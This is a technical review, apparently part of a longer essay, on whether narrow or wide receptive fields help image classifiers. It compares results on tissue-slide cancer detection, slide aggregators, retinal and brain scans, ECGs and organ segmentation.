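The design of the tissue test somewhat supports the explanation. All validation crops came from one medical centre and test crops from another, and neither centre supplied training crops. Relying on a feature that predicted cancer only at the training centres would therefore have lowered the test score. Three of the five centres had their slides scanned on the same machine and the other two each used a different one, so a new centre can also mean a new scanner.

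Network size does not explain the better results of the networks with narrow receptive fields, either. A standard ResNet-50 block with $c$ filters in its middle layer has $4c^2 + 9c^2 + 4c^2 = 17c^2$ weights. When the middle layer has a 1×1 kernel and 2.5 times as many filters, the block has $4c^2 + 2.5c^2 + 10c^2 = 16.5c^2$ weights, or 97% of the original.

They also report no trouble fitting the tissue training data. The wider networks evidently learned the training crops and then did worse on new ones, as we would expect if they relied on features that do not carry over. The published comparison counts any run that failed to fit the training data as chance accuracy, which is questionable. This rule should have made little difference on tissue, because the networks fit that data, but some of the 9-pixel field's low scores on digits may reflect a failure to train.

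Pawlowski and colleagues did not identify a spurious feature in the tissue, or add, remove or alter one to see how the networks responded. Several obvious candidates would not explain why the wider networks scored lower. The positive crops come from around lesions and the negative ones from healthy slides, so a wide field might pick up some difference in the surrounding tissue. But the test crops have the same difference, which would have helped the wider networks. Stain colour and scanner noise do change between hospitals, but they fit inside nine pixels and could mislead the narrow networks too. If a spurious feature explains the lower scores, the wider networks must have used larger patterns that either changed between hospitals or were specific to the training lesions.

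The second possibility is hard to dismiss because there were so few lesions. The ranges below cover the three crop sizes:

| Lesion's share of the crop | Unique training lesions | Unique test lesions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–1% | 33–173 | 5–11 |
| 1–10% | 176–235 | 15–18 |
| 10–50% | 68–101 | 15–17 |
| 50–100% | 20–27 | 8–13 |

One training set had 11,750 positive crops but only 235 different lesions, and the lesions may not have been independent either. Pawlowski and colleagues' released code takes its crops from CAMELYON17, the part of the collection with all five centres. In that part, Litjens and colleagues outlined lesions in only ten slides per centre. If Pawlowski and colleagues used no other slides, the lesions from their three training centres came from at most 30 slides. With so few independent cases, many irrelevant features will match the labels by chance, and a wider receptive field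 takes in more of them.

Such an accidental match is still a spurious correlation, but adding more lesions from the same hospitals would make these matches rarer while leaving a stable hospital cue in place. If the 9-pixel field kept its lead with ten times as many lesions, the case for a systematic cue would be much stronger.

The test sets were even smaller than the training sets. On a balanced test, a network that missed every crop of one lesion would lose about 10 points of accuracy if there were five test lesions and about three points if there were 18. Variation across the six seeds does not capture this uncertainty because all six networks were tested on the same lesions.

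Two choices in the network design also make the result harder to interpret. The networks used instance normalisation, so even the 9-pixel ones were not strictly local. The comparison of field sizes used only max pooling, although mean and attention pooling did better on the smallest lesions. The field sizes might rank differently with those pooling methods.

Pawlowski and colleagues examined saliency maps, which mark the pixels where a small change would most affect the output. For the tissue images, the maps overlapped weakly with the lesion outlines. The researchers took this as evidence that the classifier focused on lesions rather than on superficial signals. That reading is generous given the weak overlap, and it does not help explain why wider receptive fields did worse.

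### One signal among many noisy patches

Theory offers another reason why a wide field might do worse, even without a misleading cue. *Local Signal Adaptivity* (Karp, Winston and colleagues, 2021) studies a simplified needle task in which each image consists of many patches. One patch, at any position, contains a fixed pattern multiplied by the label, +1 or −1, and the others contain random noise.

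Suppose there are 1,000 noise patches and the network already has a filter that matches the pattern perfectly. The filter's response is +1 or −1 at the signal patch and random at every other patch, with a standard deviation of about 0.22 at the noise level in the paper's model. The sum of the noise responses has a standard deviation of 6.9, so the sign of the total is right only about 56% of the time. The network does much better if it sets all responses between −0.8 and 0.8 to zero and moves the rest 0.8 closer to zero. Only about one noise patch in 4,000 then contributes anything, and the answer is right more than 99% of the time.

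Karp and colleagues proved that a small convolutional network learns both the filter and the threshold through ordinary gradient descent. A linearised version, whose features stay fixed during training, needs many more features to do the same. In experiments with small photographs on noisy backgrounds, a convolutional network kept about 97% or more of its accuracy at the highest noise level, while the linearised network kept as little as 70%.

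Convolutional networks can therefore learn to ignore surroundings unrelated to the label, but the theorem does not cover surroundings that predict the label.

How much data this takes depends on the architecture. Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024), in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, analysed a similar task with $k$ patches of $d$ values each and noise of variance $\sigma^2$. They compared three kinds of network:

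| Network | Training images needed | Relative number for $k = 100$, $d = 81$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected: every unit depends on the whole image | at least $\sigma^2 k^2 d$ | 810,000 |
| Locally connected: one separate filter per patch | at least $\sigma^2 k d$ | 8,100 |
| Convolutional: one shared filter for all patches | about $\sigma^2 (k + d)$ | 181 |

The last column leaves out the noise level, constants and logarithmic factors, so only the large differences between rows are meaningful. A fully connected network has to learn which inputs belong together in a patch, then learn the pattern separately at each of the $k$ positions. Local filters remove the need to learn the patches, and sharing one filter across positions lets the network learn the pattern just once. *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data* (2024) reports a similar advantage in deeper networks, where without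 shared filters the amount of data needed to handle sparse signals would grow exponentially with the number of levels in the data.

In the analysis by Lahoti and colleagues, the filter is exactly as wide as the patch that can hold the signal. A wider filter would also have to learn to ignore the inputs around the signal. A 9-pixel filter has 81 inputs per colour channel, a 33-pixel filter has 1,089, and a 177-pixel filter has 31,329. If the amount of data needed grows with the number of inputs, a wide field lowers accuracy on a small dataset even when nothing around the signal is related to the label. This extrapolates from the theorem and probably overstates the loss for Pawlowski's networks, which build wide fields from small kernels and keep the total number of weights fixed.

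*Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks* (2020) supports this with an earlier result, for a task in which the label depends on $k$ neighbouring inputs out of $n$. According to Lahoti and colleagues' summary, a convolutional network can learn the task from a number of examples proportional to $2^k n$. That number grows only linearly with the input length $n$, but it doubles each time $k$ increases by one. It is an upper bound, so a better method might need fewer examples.

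If the visible difference between cancer and healthy tissue is about one cell wide, this would favour the 9-pixel field. The digit result is consistent with this explanation, because a network cannot recognise a 3 from a 9-pixel piece, however much data it trains on.

### Max pooling and small objects

Pawlowski and colleagues used the same simplified task to compare mean, max, attention and log-sum-exp pooling, the last of which is a smooth approximation of the maximum. All four gave similar accuracy when the digits were relatively large, but for small digits max pooling was best and needed the fewest passes through the training data.

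With a 33-pixel receptive field on the largest canvas, a digit affects at most about 0.4% of the positions. Mean pooling gives the digit only that much weight unless the network first learns to suppress its responses to the clutter. Max pooling keeps the strongest response in each channel and, during training, sends the gradient back only to the position that produced it. Max pooling and log-sum-exp also performed best when positive images were very rare or very common in the training set.

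Most of the networks failed to fit even the training images of needle MNIST when the digits were small, though all of them could memorise the same number of images of random noise. Pawlowski and colleagues suggest that structured clutter is harder to handle than noise, which seems plausible because the clutter digits share strokes with the 3.

On tissue images, with a 9-pixel receptive field, mean and attention pooling did best for the smallest lesions. Pawlowski and colleagues warn that the small dataset may have affected this result. The difference could also be real, since a metastasis often consists of many similar cells, and averaging can combine weak evidence from all of them.

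### Newer needle tests

In *Efficient Classification of Very Large Images with Tiny Objects*, Kong and Henao (2021) rebuilt needle CAMELYON with crops 1,024 pixels wide, lesions that fill 0.1–1% of the area, and 6,000 training images. A BagNet scored 70.0%. Their own Zoom-In network scored 76.0%, or 78.1% with a larger feature extractor. The Zoom-In network chooses promising regions from a reduced copy of the image, then classifies 32-pixel tiles from those regions at full resolution. It can therefore use wide context to choose regions, while its detailed features still come from small tiles.

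Zoom-In also has a training step that penalizes it for predicting "cancer" from the background. In this step, it classifies a positive image using only tiles to which it gave low importance. Its gain over the BagNet may come from this step, the choice of regions or the different feature extractor. Kong and Henao tested only one BagNet on this dataset, so their results do not show how accuracy changes with receptive field size.

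*Iterative Patch Selection for High-Resolution Image Recognition* by Bergner, Lippert and Mahendran (2022) reports a larger difference. The task was to recognise speed limit signs, some of them tiny, in 1.3-megapixel road photographs, with only 747 training images. A convolutional network that processed the whole photograph scored 84.1%. When Bergner and colleagues cut each photograph into 192 patches, processed each patch separately with the same type of network, and combined the results with attention, accuracy rose to 98.4%. Each feature could then depend on at most a 100-pixel square. But the whole-image network had no attention step, so the 14-point gain combines the effects of a smaller receptive field and better pooling.

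Their results also suggest that the best pooling depends on the object. Averaging the scores of the two highest-scoring patches, which is close to max pooling, reached 98.2% on the road signs. On whole CAMELYON slides, the best version of this method had an AUC (the chance of ranking a random positive slide above a random negative one) of 84.4%, compared with 98.1% for attention over selected patches. This resembles the difference Pawlowski and colleagues found between digits and tissue. Bergner and colleagues report that plain max pooling overfitted in early experiments.

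In *Visual Haystacks* (2024), a benchmark for models that combine images and text, the needle is one relevant image among many. *Effect of Patch Size on Fine-Tuning Vision Transformers in Two-Dimensional and Three-Dimensional Medical Image Classification* (2026) finds that smaller patches generally improve accuracy. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 49.5% with 64-pixel patches to 81.0% with single-pixel patches. Smaller patches preserve finer detail but do not narrow a transformer's receptive field. None of these papers repeats Pawlowski's comparison of receptive field sizes with more lesions or with a known spurious cue.

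A wide receptive field can help a network find small objects. Hu and Ramanan (2017) found in *Finding Tiny Faces* that context was crucial for face detection, and they used templates in which 99% of the area lay outside the face. Their detector reached an average precision of 82% on WIDER FACE, a standard test, compared with 29–64% for earlier methods, although they also changed how it handled different sizes. A face only a few pixels wide contains little detail, and the head and shoulders around it are a reliable clue in almost any photograph. A detector also trains on boxes that mark each face, whereas the tissue networks had to learn which part of the crop mattered from a yes-or-no label.

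## Do tissue-slide classifiers need wide context?

The needle CAMELYON crops covered at most about a millimetre of tissue. Hospitals need a diagnosis for the whole slide, and how much of the slide a classifier has to combine depends on the task. Recognising a lymphocyte takes little more than the cell itself, while grading a colon cancer involves the shape of entire glands. Networks clearly benefit from seeing the tissue around cells and ducts, provided that they keep the fine detail. Relating distant parts of a slide helps less, and less consistently. In a 2026 test on slides from hospitals outside the training data, classifiers that related patches to each other did worse than plain max pooling.

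### One label for thousands of patches

A whole-slide image is a scan of a stained tissue section at microscope resolution. It can have more than a billion pixels, too many for most networks to process at once. Guo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Context Matters*, describe the usual solution, which has three steps:

1. Software cuts the tissue into patches. A common size is 256 pixels at 0.5 micrometres per pixel, or 128 micrometres of tissue. That is about nine cells across, using the earlier estimate of 14 micrometres per cell.
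2. An encoder turns each patch into a vector. The encoder is usually a pathology foundation model, a large network pre-trained on tissue images, and its weights often stay fixed.
3. An aggregator merges the patch vectors into one vector for the slide, from which a final layer predicts the label.

Multiple-instance learning means training on groups of inputs, with one label per group. In one collection of stomach slides, the median slide with cancer had 3,657 patches, covering 60 square millimetres, and the label did not indicate which patches contained the cancer.

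The aggregator determines whether patches can influence each other's features. With mean or max pooling they cannot. The same is true of attention-based multiple-instance learning (ABMIL), which *A Deployment-Friendly Foundational Framework for Efficient Computational Pathology* (2026) describes as simple and consistently competitive on foundation-model features. ABMIL computes a weighted average of the patch vectors $x_i$:

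$$z = \sum_i a_i x_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{s(x_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(x_j)}}$$

Here $s$ is a small network that scores one patch at a time. Other patches affect the weight $a_i$ only through the denominator, which makes the weights add up to 1. Moving the patches around the slide does not change the result. These aggregators process a slide much as a BagNet processes a photograph, but with larger patches and a stronger encoder.

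Other aggregators relate patches to each other. TransMIL uses self-attention, so a patch's vector can include information from anywhere on the slide. Graph aggregators pass information between neighbouring patches or regions.

### Context around a cell

Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CytoFormer*, trained a network to identify the type of a single cell from a small crop centred on its nucleus. They derived the training labels from gene activity measured in the same cells. To choose the crop size, they took 500,000 training cells and 100,000 test cells of 17 types, and cropped the same cells at four widths. They resized every crop to 224 pixels:

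| Crop width (micrometres) | Micrometres per pixel | Macro-F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 0.125 | 79.1 | 86.1% |
| 56 | 0.25 | 83.3 | 87.2% |
| 112 | 0.5 | 82.5 | 86.6% |
| 224 | 1 | 77.1 | 83.6% |

The F1 score combines precision, the share of positive predictions that are right, with recall, the share of actual positives that the model finds. Macro-F1 averages the scores of all classes, so rare cell types count as much as common ones.

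The 56-micrometre crop, about four cells wide, did best. A 28-micrometre crop contains little besides the nucleus and leaves out the surroundings that help distinguish, for example, connective tissue from the lining of blood vessels. In a 224-micrometre crop, the nucleus has too few pixels to show its structure.

Because of the resizing, these results do not show that wide context is harmful. High-magnification scanners typically record about 0.25 micrometres per pixel. If these slides had that resolution, enlarging the 28-micrometre crops added no detail, and the 4.2-point gain from 28 to 56 micrometres came from context alone. Beyond 56 micrometres, each doubling of the width halves the resolution. The 112-micrometre crop lost only 0.8 points, so its extra context may have made up for some of the lost detail.

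The test also provides little evidence about spurious context. For 14 of the 16 organs in the full dataset, Yao and colleagues took training and test cells from different parts of the same tissue sections. A link between cell type and surroundings that existed in only one section could therefore have helped the classifier on test cells as well as training cells.

### Small receptive fields and blacked-out surroundings

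At the scale of a patch, the best evidence for narrow receptive fields, apart from needle CAMELYON, comes from another BagNet. Paschali, Naeem and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning Under the Microscope*, gave a BagNet with a 9-pixel field an extra training branch that averages the features of several patches and predicts their shared label. They gave ResNet-50 the same branch and compared the two on colorectal tissue and on CAMELYON16, an earlier part of the CAMELYON collection:

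| Network | Colorectal, single patches | Colorectal, groups | CAMELYON16, single patches | CAMELYON16, groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with extra branch | 86.0% | 93.0% | 83.8% | 84.9% |
| BagNet without extra branch | 87.3% | 92.0% | 82.6% | 84.6% |
| BagNet with extra branch | 89.9% | 98.0% | 85.4% | 86.9% |

With the extra branch, the BagNet beat ResNet-50 by roughly 2 to 5 points. But the colorectal dataset had only 100 images, from ten slides and nine patients, so the five-point lead amounts to about five images. On CAMELYON16 the lead was at most two points, and Paschali and colleagues trained each network only once. Without the extra branch, the BagNet performed about as well as ResNet-50, which suggests that the narrow field helped only when combined with the new training method.

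Paschali and colleagues used CAMELYON16 at full resolution, where nine pixels span about 2 micrometres, much less than in needle CAMELYON, where they span about one cell. A nucleus is around 50 pixels wide at full resolution, so each feature covers about 3% of its area and can capture colour and fine texture, but not the nucleus's size or shape. The network still matched or beat ResNet-50, which suggests that much of the signal in these datasets is extremely local. However, all the test patches came from the same collections as the training patches, so the result does not show that local features carry over better to a new hospital.

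In *Does context matter in digital pathology?*, Tomaszewska, Sperkowski and Biecek (2023) report results that seem to suggest the opposite. They used PatchCamelyon, whose images are 96 pixels wide but whose labels depend only on whether the central 32×32 pixels contain tumour. They tested six networks trained on the full images, gradually blacking out the surroundings from the outside in. With only the central square left, recall fell by 0.40 to 0.84 from initial values of 0.78 to 0.86, so even the least affected networks missed more than half of the tumours.

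The trained networks clearly used the surroundings, but this does not mean that the task requires them. Tomaszewska and colleagues did not retrain any network on the masked images, so none had been trained to classify the central square alone. The black borders are also unlike anything in the training data. One transformer's recall fell from 0.84 to about zero, which means it labelled almost every image "normal", even when the tumour in the middle was obvious. This drop seems to be more a reaction to the black pixels than an effect of having less information.

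The way networks combine evidence may also explain part of the drop. Tumours are usually larger than the central square, which makes up only a ninth of the image, so in many positive images the surroundings also contain tumour. A network that averages evidence over all positions would lose most of its evidence for tumour when the surroundings are blacked out, which would lower recall but not necessarily precision. Precision fell by at most 0.14, much less than recall.

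Using the surroundings can also cause mistakes. As the border grew, some images switched from a false "tumour" to a correct "normal", and Tomaszewska and colleagues suggest that the networks had responded to tumour cells outside the central square. Other images switched from a missed tumour to a correct detection, possibly because normal tissue around the square had outweighed the tumour inside it. Training a network from the start on only the central squares would show how much accuracy the surroundings add.

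### Context across a duct or gland

Some diagnoses require more context than a small patch contains. In ductal carcinoma in situ, the cancer cells are confined to a milk duct, while in invasive ductal carcinoma, the same kind of cell has spread into the surrounding tissue. A crop of the cells alone may look the same in both cases, so the network needs to detect the duct. The cells of invasive lobular carcinoma, by contrast, are scattered individually and are hard to make out at low magnification.

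van Rijthoven, Balkenhol and colleagues (2020), in *HookNet*, measured this trade-off on breast cancer slides. They trained five versions of the U-Net, which labels every point of an image, on inputs of the same size in pixels but at different resolutions. A lower resolution therefore gave each network a wider view with less detail. HookNet itself combines two U-Nets centred on the same point, one with a narrow, sharp view and one with a wide, coarse view. It passes features from the wide view to the network that produces the detailed labels. These are the F1 scores:

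| Resolution (micrometres per pixel) | Input width (mm) | Ductal in situ | Invasive ductal | Invasive lobular | All six tissue classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 2.3 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| HookNet: 0.5 and 8 | 0.14 and 2.3 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

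No single view worked well for all three cancers. HookNet almost matched the widest view on ductal carcinoma in situ and beat the sharpest one on lobular carcinoma. All the networks had about 50 million weights, so size does not explain the gain. (The 0.91 is the best of four settings for balancing the two views during training; the others scored 0.87 to 0.90.)

The result was weaker on lung tissue, where HookNet scored 0.73 and the sharpest single view scored 0.70, a difference that was not statistically significant. HookNet's wide view also covered less tissue in that test, at 2 micrometres per pixel instead of 8.

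In the breast dataset, the networks could have used staining as a shortcut, because the lobular slides were newly cut and stained for the study while the ductal slides came from routine diagnosis. This is unlikely to be the main explanation for the scores, since overall colour survives at low resolution and the coarsest network still scored only 0.20 on lobular carcinoma. However, the 18 test slides did not come from a separate hospital, so the wide view may include other cues that would not carry over to one.

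An earlier experiment on colorectal cancer supports the same idea. Pathologists grade this cancer partly by how distorted its glands are, and a gland may not fit inside a standard patch. In *Context-Aware Convolutional Neural Network for Grading of Colorectal Cancer Histology Images*, Shaban, Awan and colleagues (2019) encoded patches 224 pixels wide, arranged the resulting vectors in the patches' original positions, and ran a second convolutional network over them. The second network's input covered 64 times the area of one patch without reducing the image resolution.

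Shaban and colleagues' context-aware network separated normal tissue, low-grade cancer and high-grade cancer with 95.7% accuracy, compared with 91.4% to 92.8% for four ordinary patch classifiers. When separating only normal tissue from cancer, it beat the best patch classifier by just 0.7 points. This difference would make sense if cancer is visible in individual cells but its grade depends on the glands. However, there were only 139 images, so the network classified about four more images correctly in the three-way task and one more in the two-way task. Shaban and colleagues also chose this design from around 100 variants using the same cross-validation results. Still, all 24 context-aware variants built on their most consistent patch encoder beat that encoder used alone.

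### Do relations between distant patches help?

Guo and colleagues argue for using context from across the whole slide, because the context a patch needs depends on its content. The edge of a tumour is best understood from the tissue next to it, for example, while an inflamed area may have more in common with other inflamed areas far away. Their aggregator, Querent, summarises each region of the slide, estimates which regions matter for a given patch, and applies self-attention only to those.

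They compared Querent with 13 other aggregators on patch vectors from PLIP, a pathology encoder from 2023. One test was to predict survival in eight types of cancer, measured by the C-index, the chance that a model correctly orders two patients by survival time. Guessing gives 0.5. Querent averaged 0.670 across the eight cancers. ABMIL and mean pooling, which simply averages the patch vectors, both scored 0.641. The five earlier aggregators based on self-attention all did worse, with averages between 0.595 and 0.628.

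Querent's gain depended on choosing the right regions. In a test on ovarian cancer types, its AUC was 0.956, compared with 0.941 for mean pooling. When Guo and colleagues had it attend to random regions instead, the AUC fell to 0.914, so access to distant patches was not enough to improve the prediction. Querent's results came from cross-validation within each dataset, which cannot show whether the relations it learned hold at new hospitals.

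Vanchhay, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination*, did test on new hospitals. They collected 5,036 stomach slides from five Korean hospitals and trained classifiers to separate cancer from normal tissue. They held out each hospital in turn, training on the other four, and averaged the five AUCs. With the same patch size and no correction for differences between hospitals, the simplest aggregator did best:

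| Aggregator | How it combines patches | Mean AUC at unseen hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Max pooling | Strongest value of each feature | 0.843 |
| ABMIL | Weighted average | 0.827 |
| CHIME-MIL | Patches, regions and a graph of regions | 0.820 |
| RoFormer | Self-attention with positions | 0.813 |
| TransMIL | Self-attention with positions | 0.807 |

Max pooling's lead over ABMIL, RoFormer and TransMIL was statistically significant. Vanchhay and colleagues extended their own design, CHIME-MIL, by correcting for each hospital's average features and combining models trained on two patch sizes. This raised its AUC to 0.837, but max pooling with the same two additions reached 0.855.

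Widening the patches from 128 to 196 micrometres made almost no difference either. The AUC of max pooling rose from 0.843 to 0.846, and that of ABMIL stayed at 0.827.

The hospitals did leave a strong trace in the features. A simple classifier could identify the hospital for 91% of slides, compared with 52% for always guessing the hospital with the most slides. Subtracting each hospital's average feature vector reduced the classifier's accuracy to 71%. The part of the trace that this removed is an offset shared by every patch, so narrowing the context would not remove it. Subtracting it improved cancer detection only slightly, and not for every aggregator.

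These results count against complex aggregators for this task, but they do not prove that the relations between patches were spurious. Vanchhay and colleagues did not publish a matching comparison on new slides from the training hospitals. If TransMIL also scored lower on those slides, ordinary overfitting would explain the results just as well. They compared three aggregators on CAMELYON16 slides from a single hospital, but all three scored above 0.99, too high to tell them apart. The label probably matters too. One patch of cancer makes a slide positive, which suits max pooling, but in Guo and colleagues' survival tests max pooling averaged only 0.612.

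Better patch features may leave less for the aggregator to add. *From Patches to Patients* (2026) reports that, across 19 foundation models, performance on single patches has a correlation of 0.97 with performance on whole slides when the slide model uses mean pooling, and 0.87 when it uses attention-based pooling (ABMIL). These encoders already combine information from across a patch, including the arrangement of neighbouring cells, so even mean pooling uses a good deal of local context.

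### Aggregators that ignore the arrangement of tissue

An aggregator may also fail to benefit from the arrangement of patches because it never learns to use that information. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Spatial Blindness in Multiple Instance Learning for Whole-Slide Image Analysis*, suggest that this happens through gradient starvation, in which the model learns to predict labels from the mix of tissue types on a slide, leaving little gradient for learning from how the tissue is arranged.

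Li and colleagues tested the idea on artificial slides made of 50 handwritten digits, each with a position. Both classes contained the same mix of digits, but in the positive class the five odd digits were close together. ABMIL scored an AUC of 0.505, as expected, since it receives no positions. TransMIL scored 0.532. Li and colleagues' own network has one part that processes the mix of patches and a graph network that processes neighbouring patches. Training both parts together gave 0.684. Training the first part alone, freezing it, and then training the graph network to correct its predictions gave 0.987, so the architecture could represent the rule even though training both parts together had failed to learn it.

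Li and colleagues shuffled the positions of patches in real slides to test whether trained aggregators depended on position. In prostate cancer grading, shuffling lowered the AUC of two existing spatial aggregators by 0.007 and 0.015, and the AUC of their own aggregator by 0.037. The existing aggregators evidently relied little on position, even though they had access to it.

The benefit for diagnosis was modest. The new method's lead over the best competitor was statistically significant on four of nine tasks, at 0.012 to 0.018. The confidence interval for one of these, stomach cancer survival, includes zero, so three is the safer count. Much of the improvement also did not depend on spatial arrangement. In prostate grading, replacing the graph network with an ABMIL that ignores positions still gave about two-thirds of the gain over the frozen part alone. The method did not significantly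 improve the separation of invasive ductal from lobular breast cancer, which fits HookNet's result that lobular cancer is easiest to recognise in a narrow, sharp view.

Li and colleagues did not test their network on slides from outside hospitals, so it is unclear whether the arrangement it learned is a core feature. Their training method would be worth repeating on slides from the five Korean hospitals, because it makes a network use relations between patches that it might not use with ordinary training.

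Other experiments suggest that useful context lies close to each patch. *MambaMIL+* (2025) reports that letting neighbouring patches overlap improved almost every aggregator it tested. *Leveraging Spatial Context for Positive Pair Sampling in Histopathology Image Representation Learning* (2025) changes how the encoder is trained. Patch encoders often learn by giving similar vectors to two altered copies of one patch. Pairing a patch with its immediate neighbour instead improved slide classification on every dataset, by more than 10 percentage points in one test on colon tissue and around 4 on breast tissue. Pairing it with a patch from anywhere on the slide gave mixed results.

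## Do models for scans, retinal photographs and ECGs need wide context?

Many of these models need much less context than standard networks provide. On retinal photographs, a network whose features each cover less than 1% of the image grades diabetic eye disease as accurately as a standard ResNet-50. Wider receptive fields clearly help with estimating age from a brain scan, grading macular degeneration and outlining organs with faint borders. Nearly all of this evidence is accuracy on test data from the same source as the training data. Such results can show that a task does not need wide context, but not that removing the context makes a model more reliable at another hospital.

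### Age and sex from brain scans

Pawlowski and Glocker (2019), in *Is Texture Predictive for Age and Sex in Brain MRI?*, built three-dimensional BagNets for magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). They used scans of 652 healthy people aged 18 to 87, with a resolution of 1 millimetre. They trained the networks on 456 people and tested them on 131:

| Receptive field (mm per side) | Average error in age (years) | Accuracy for sex |
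|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5.53 | 83.2% |
| 17 | 5.32 | 84.0% |
| 33 | 4.98 | 84.0% |
| 177 | 3.86 | 80.9% |

Field size affected the prediction of age much more than the prediction of sex. The error in predicted age fell each time the field widened, and was 30% lower with the widest field than with the narrowest. For sex, the best network classified four more of the 131 people correctly than the worst. Pawlowski and Glocker found that networks with wider fields fitted the training data better, and warn that they might overfit. If they did, they still predicted age more accurately.

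The narrowest field also did surprisingly well. If the ages were spread evenly from 18 to 87, always guessing the middle would give an average error of about 17 years. It may have done well because a network can measure amounts by averaging local features. The brain shrinks with age and the fluid-filled spaces inside it grow, so the share of positions that contain fluid helps predict age. A network can calculate that share without relating any position to another.

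Like the networks in the needle tests, these used instance normalisation, so even the 9-millimetre features could depend on averages over the whole scan. All the scans came from one dataset, with no test at another site.

### Lesions in the retina

A group at the University of Tübingen has tested BagNets with 33-pixel fields on several kinds of retinal image. In *This actually looks like that*, Djoumessi, Bah and colleagues (2024) used cross-sectional scans from optical coherence tomography (OCT) to detect drusen, small fatty deposits under the retina. A ResNet-50 with a 427-pixel field classified 99.4% of the 498 test scans correctly and a BagNet 98.8%, a difference of three scans.

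The paper's own version, Proto-BagNet, compares patches with typical examples learned in training. It scored 96.8%. Its field is also 33 pixels wide, so the lower score must come from the other changes to the design. The drusen were small enough to fit inside one patch, so a wide field could help little on this task. The test scans came from the same collection as the training scans.

Djoumessi, Ofosu Mensah and Berens (2025), in *A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Medical Image Classification*, compared two diseases in photographs of the retina. Diabetic retinopathy damages the retina's blood vessels, and macular degeneration affects the centre of the retina. They also added attention layers to both convolutional networks and tested two transformers:

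| Network | Accuracy, diabetic retinopathy | Accuracy, macular degeneration |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | 85.9% | 74.5% |
| BagNet-33 with attention | 86.0% | 76.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 85.7% | 78.2% |
| ResNet-50 with attention | 85.4% | 78.6% |
| Swin | 84.4% | 78.0% |
| ViT | 81.1% | 76.3% |

(The networks chose between five grades of retinopathy and six of macular degeneration. Always choosing the commonest grade would give 73% and 49%.)

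The BagNet matched ResNet-50 on diabetic retinopathy but scored 3.7 points lower on macular degeneration, a difference of roughly 190 images in a test set of about 5,100. Djoumessi and colleagues suggest that wide receptive fields help with macular degeneration because its lesions are larger.

The attention results support this. The added attention layers let the BagNet exchange information within windows 10 positions wide. With 8 pixels between positions, a feature could then depend on a region at least 9 × 8 + 33 = 105 pixels wide. Adding the layers recovered 2.3 of the 3.7 points on macular degeneration and changed almost nothing on diabetic retinopathy. It also nearly quadrupled the number of weights, so context may not explain the whole gain.

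Swin and ViT were no more accurate than ResNet-50, despite their attention layers. However, for macular degeneration, Swin had the best kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. The comparison is also slightly uneven because the transformers received images 384 pixels wide, while the dataset's images were 512 pixels wide. Accuracy at another site is unknown for all these networks because the test and training photographs came from the same two collections.

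### Do ECG classifiers work best with small fields?

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity over time. In *Optimizing Neural Network Scale for ECG Classification*, Lee, Jo and Kwon (2023) trained one-dimensional ResNets on 10-second recordings, varying the number of layers and channels and the width of the kernels. Networks with fewer layers, more channels and narrower kernels generally did best. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because heartbeats repeat. A receptive field covering one or two beats would then contain the essential information, and averaging over the recording would combine many examples of the same pattern.

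They did not vary the receptive field on its own, but the formula from earlier gives an estimate for each network. The table assumes that each of a network's four blocks halves the length of the signal in its first convolution. It shows networks with the largest number of channels, on a dataset of about 88,000 recordings with 26 possible diagnoses:

| Residual layers per block | Kernel width | Estimated field (seconds) | Macro-F1 |
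|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3.4 | 0.662 |
| 4 | 3 | 7.2 | 0.669 |
| 8 | 3 | 14.9 | 0.658 |
| 16 | 3 | 30.3 | 0.661 |
| 2 | 9 | 13.5 | 0.663 |
| 2 | 15 | 23.6 | 0.646 |
| 16 | 15 | 212 | 0.622 |

The best network has a field of about 7 seconds, or around eight beats at a normal heart rate. With kernels of width 3, widening the field from 3 to 30 seconds barely changes the score. The score drops with kernels of width 15, even though the shallow network with those kernels has a narrower field than the deepest network with kernels of width 3. Kernel width therefore seems to matter more than field size.

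In another experiment, Lee and colleagues cut the recordings to 1 second, so that even the smallest network's receptive field was wider than the whole input. Wider kernels still correlated with lower scores (−0.68, compared with −0.92 for the full recordings).

About 3 seconds of context is enough to come close to the best score on this dataset, but the results don't show that wider fields do harm. Each score is the best of 50 training configurations, and differences of less than 0.01 may be due to chance. The recordings came from five databases in the United States, Germany and China, but Lee and colleagues pooled them before splitting off the test set, so they didn't test the networks on recordings from new hospitals.

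### Outlining organs

Segmentation means labelling every pixel, for example as kidney or background. The usual measure is the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions, divided by the sum of their areas. A perfect prediction scores 1.

Loos, Pardasani and Awasthi (2024), in *Demystifying the Effect of Receptive Field Size in U-Net Models*, trained ten U-Nets with receptive fields from 54 to 570 pixels on images 576 pixels wide. They varied the receptive field by changing the kernel width and the number of downsampling steps, and adjusted the number of channels so that every network had about 31 million weights.

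| Structure and image type | Dice, 54-pixel field | Dice, 204-pixel field | Dice, 570-pixel field | Field where Dice levelled off, according to Loos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs, X-ray | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 54 or less |
| Fetal head, ultrasound (500 images) | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 146–204 |
| Fetal head, ultrasound (about 20,700 images) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 146–204 |
| Thyroid, ultrasound | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 146–204 |
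| Kidneys, MRI | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 298–360 |
| Nerve, ultrasound | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 298–360 |

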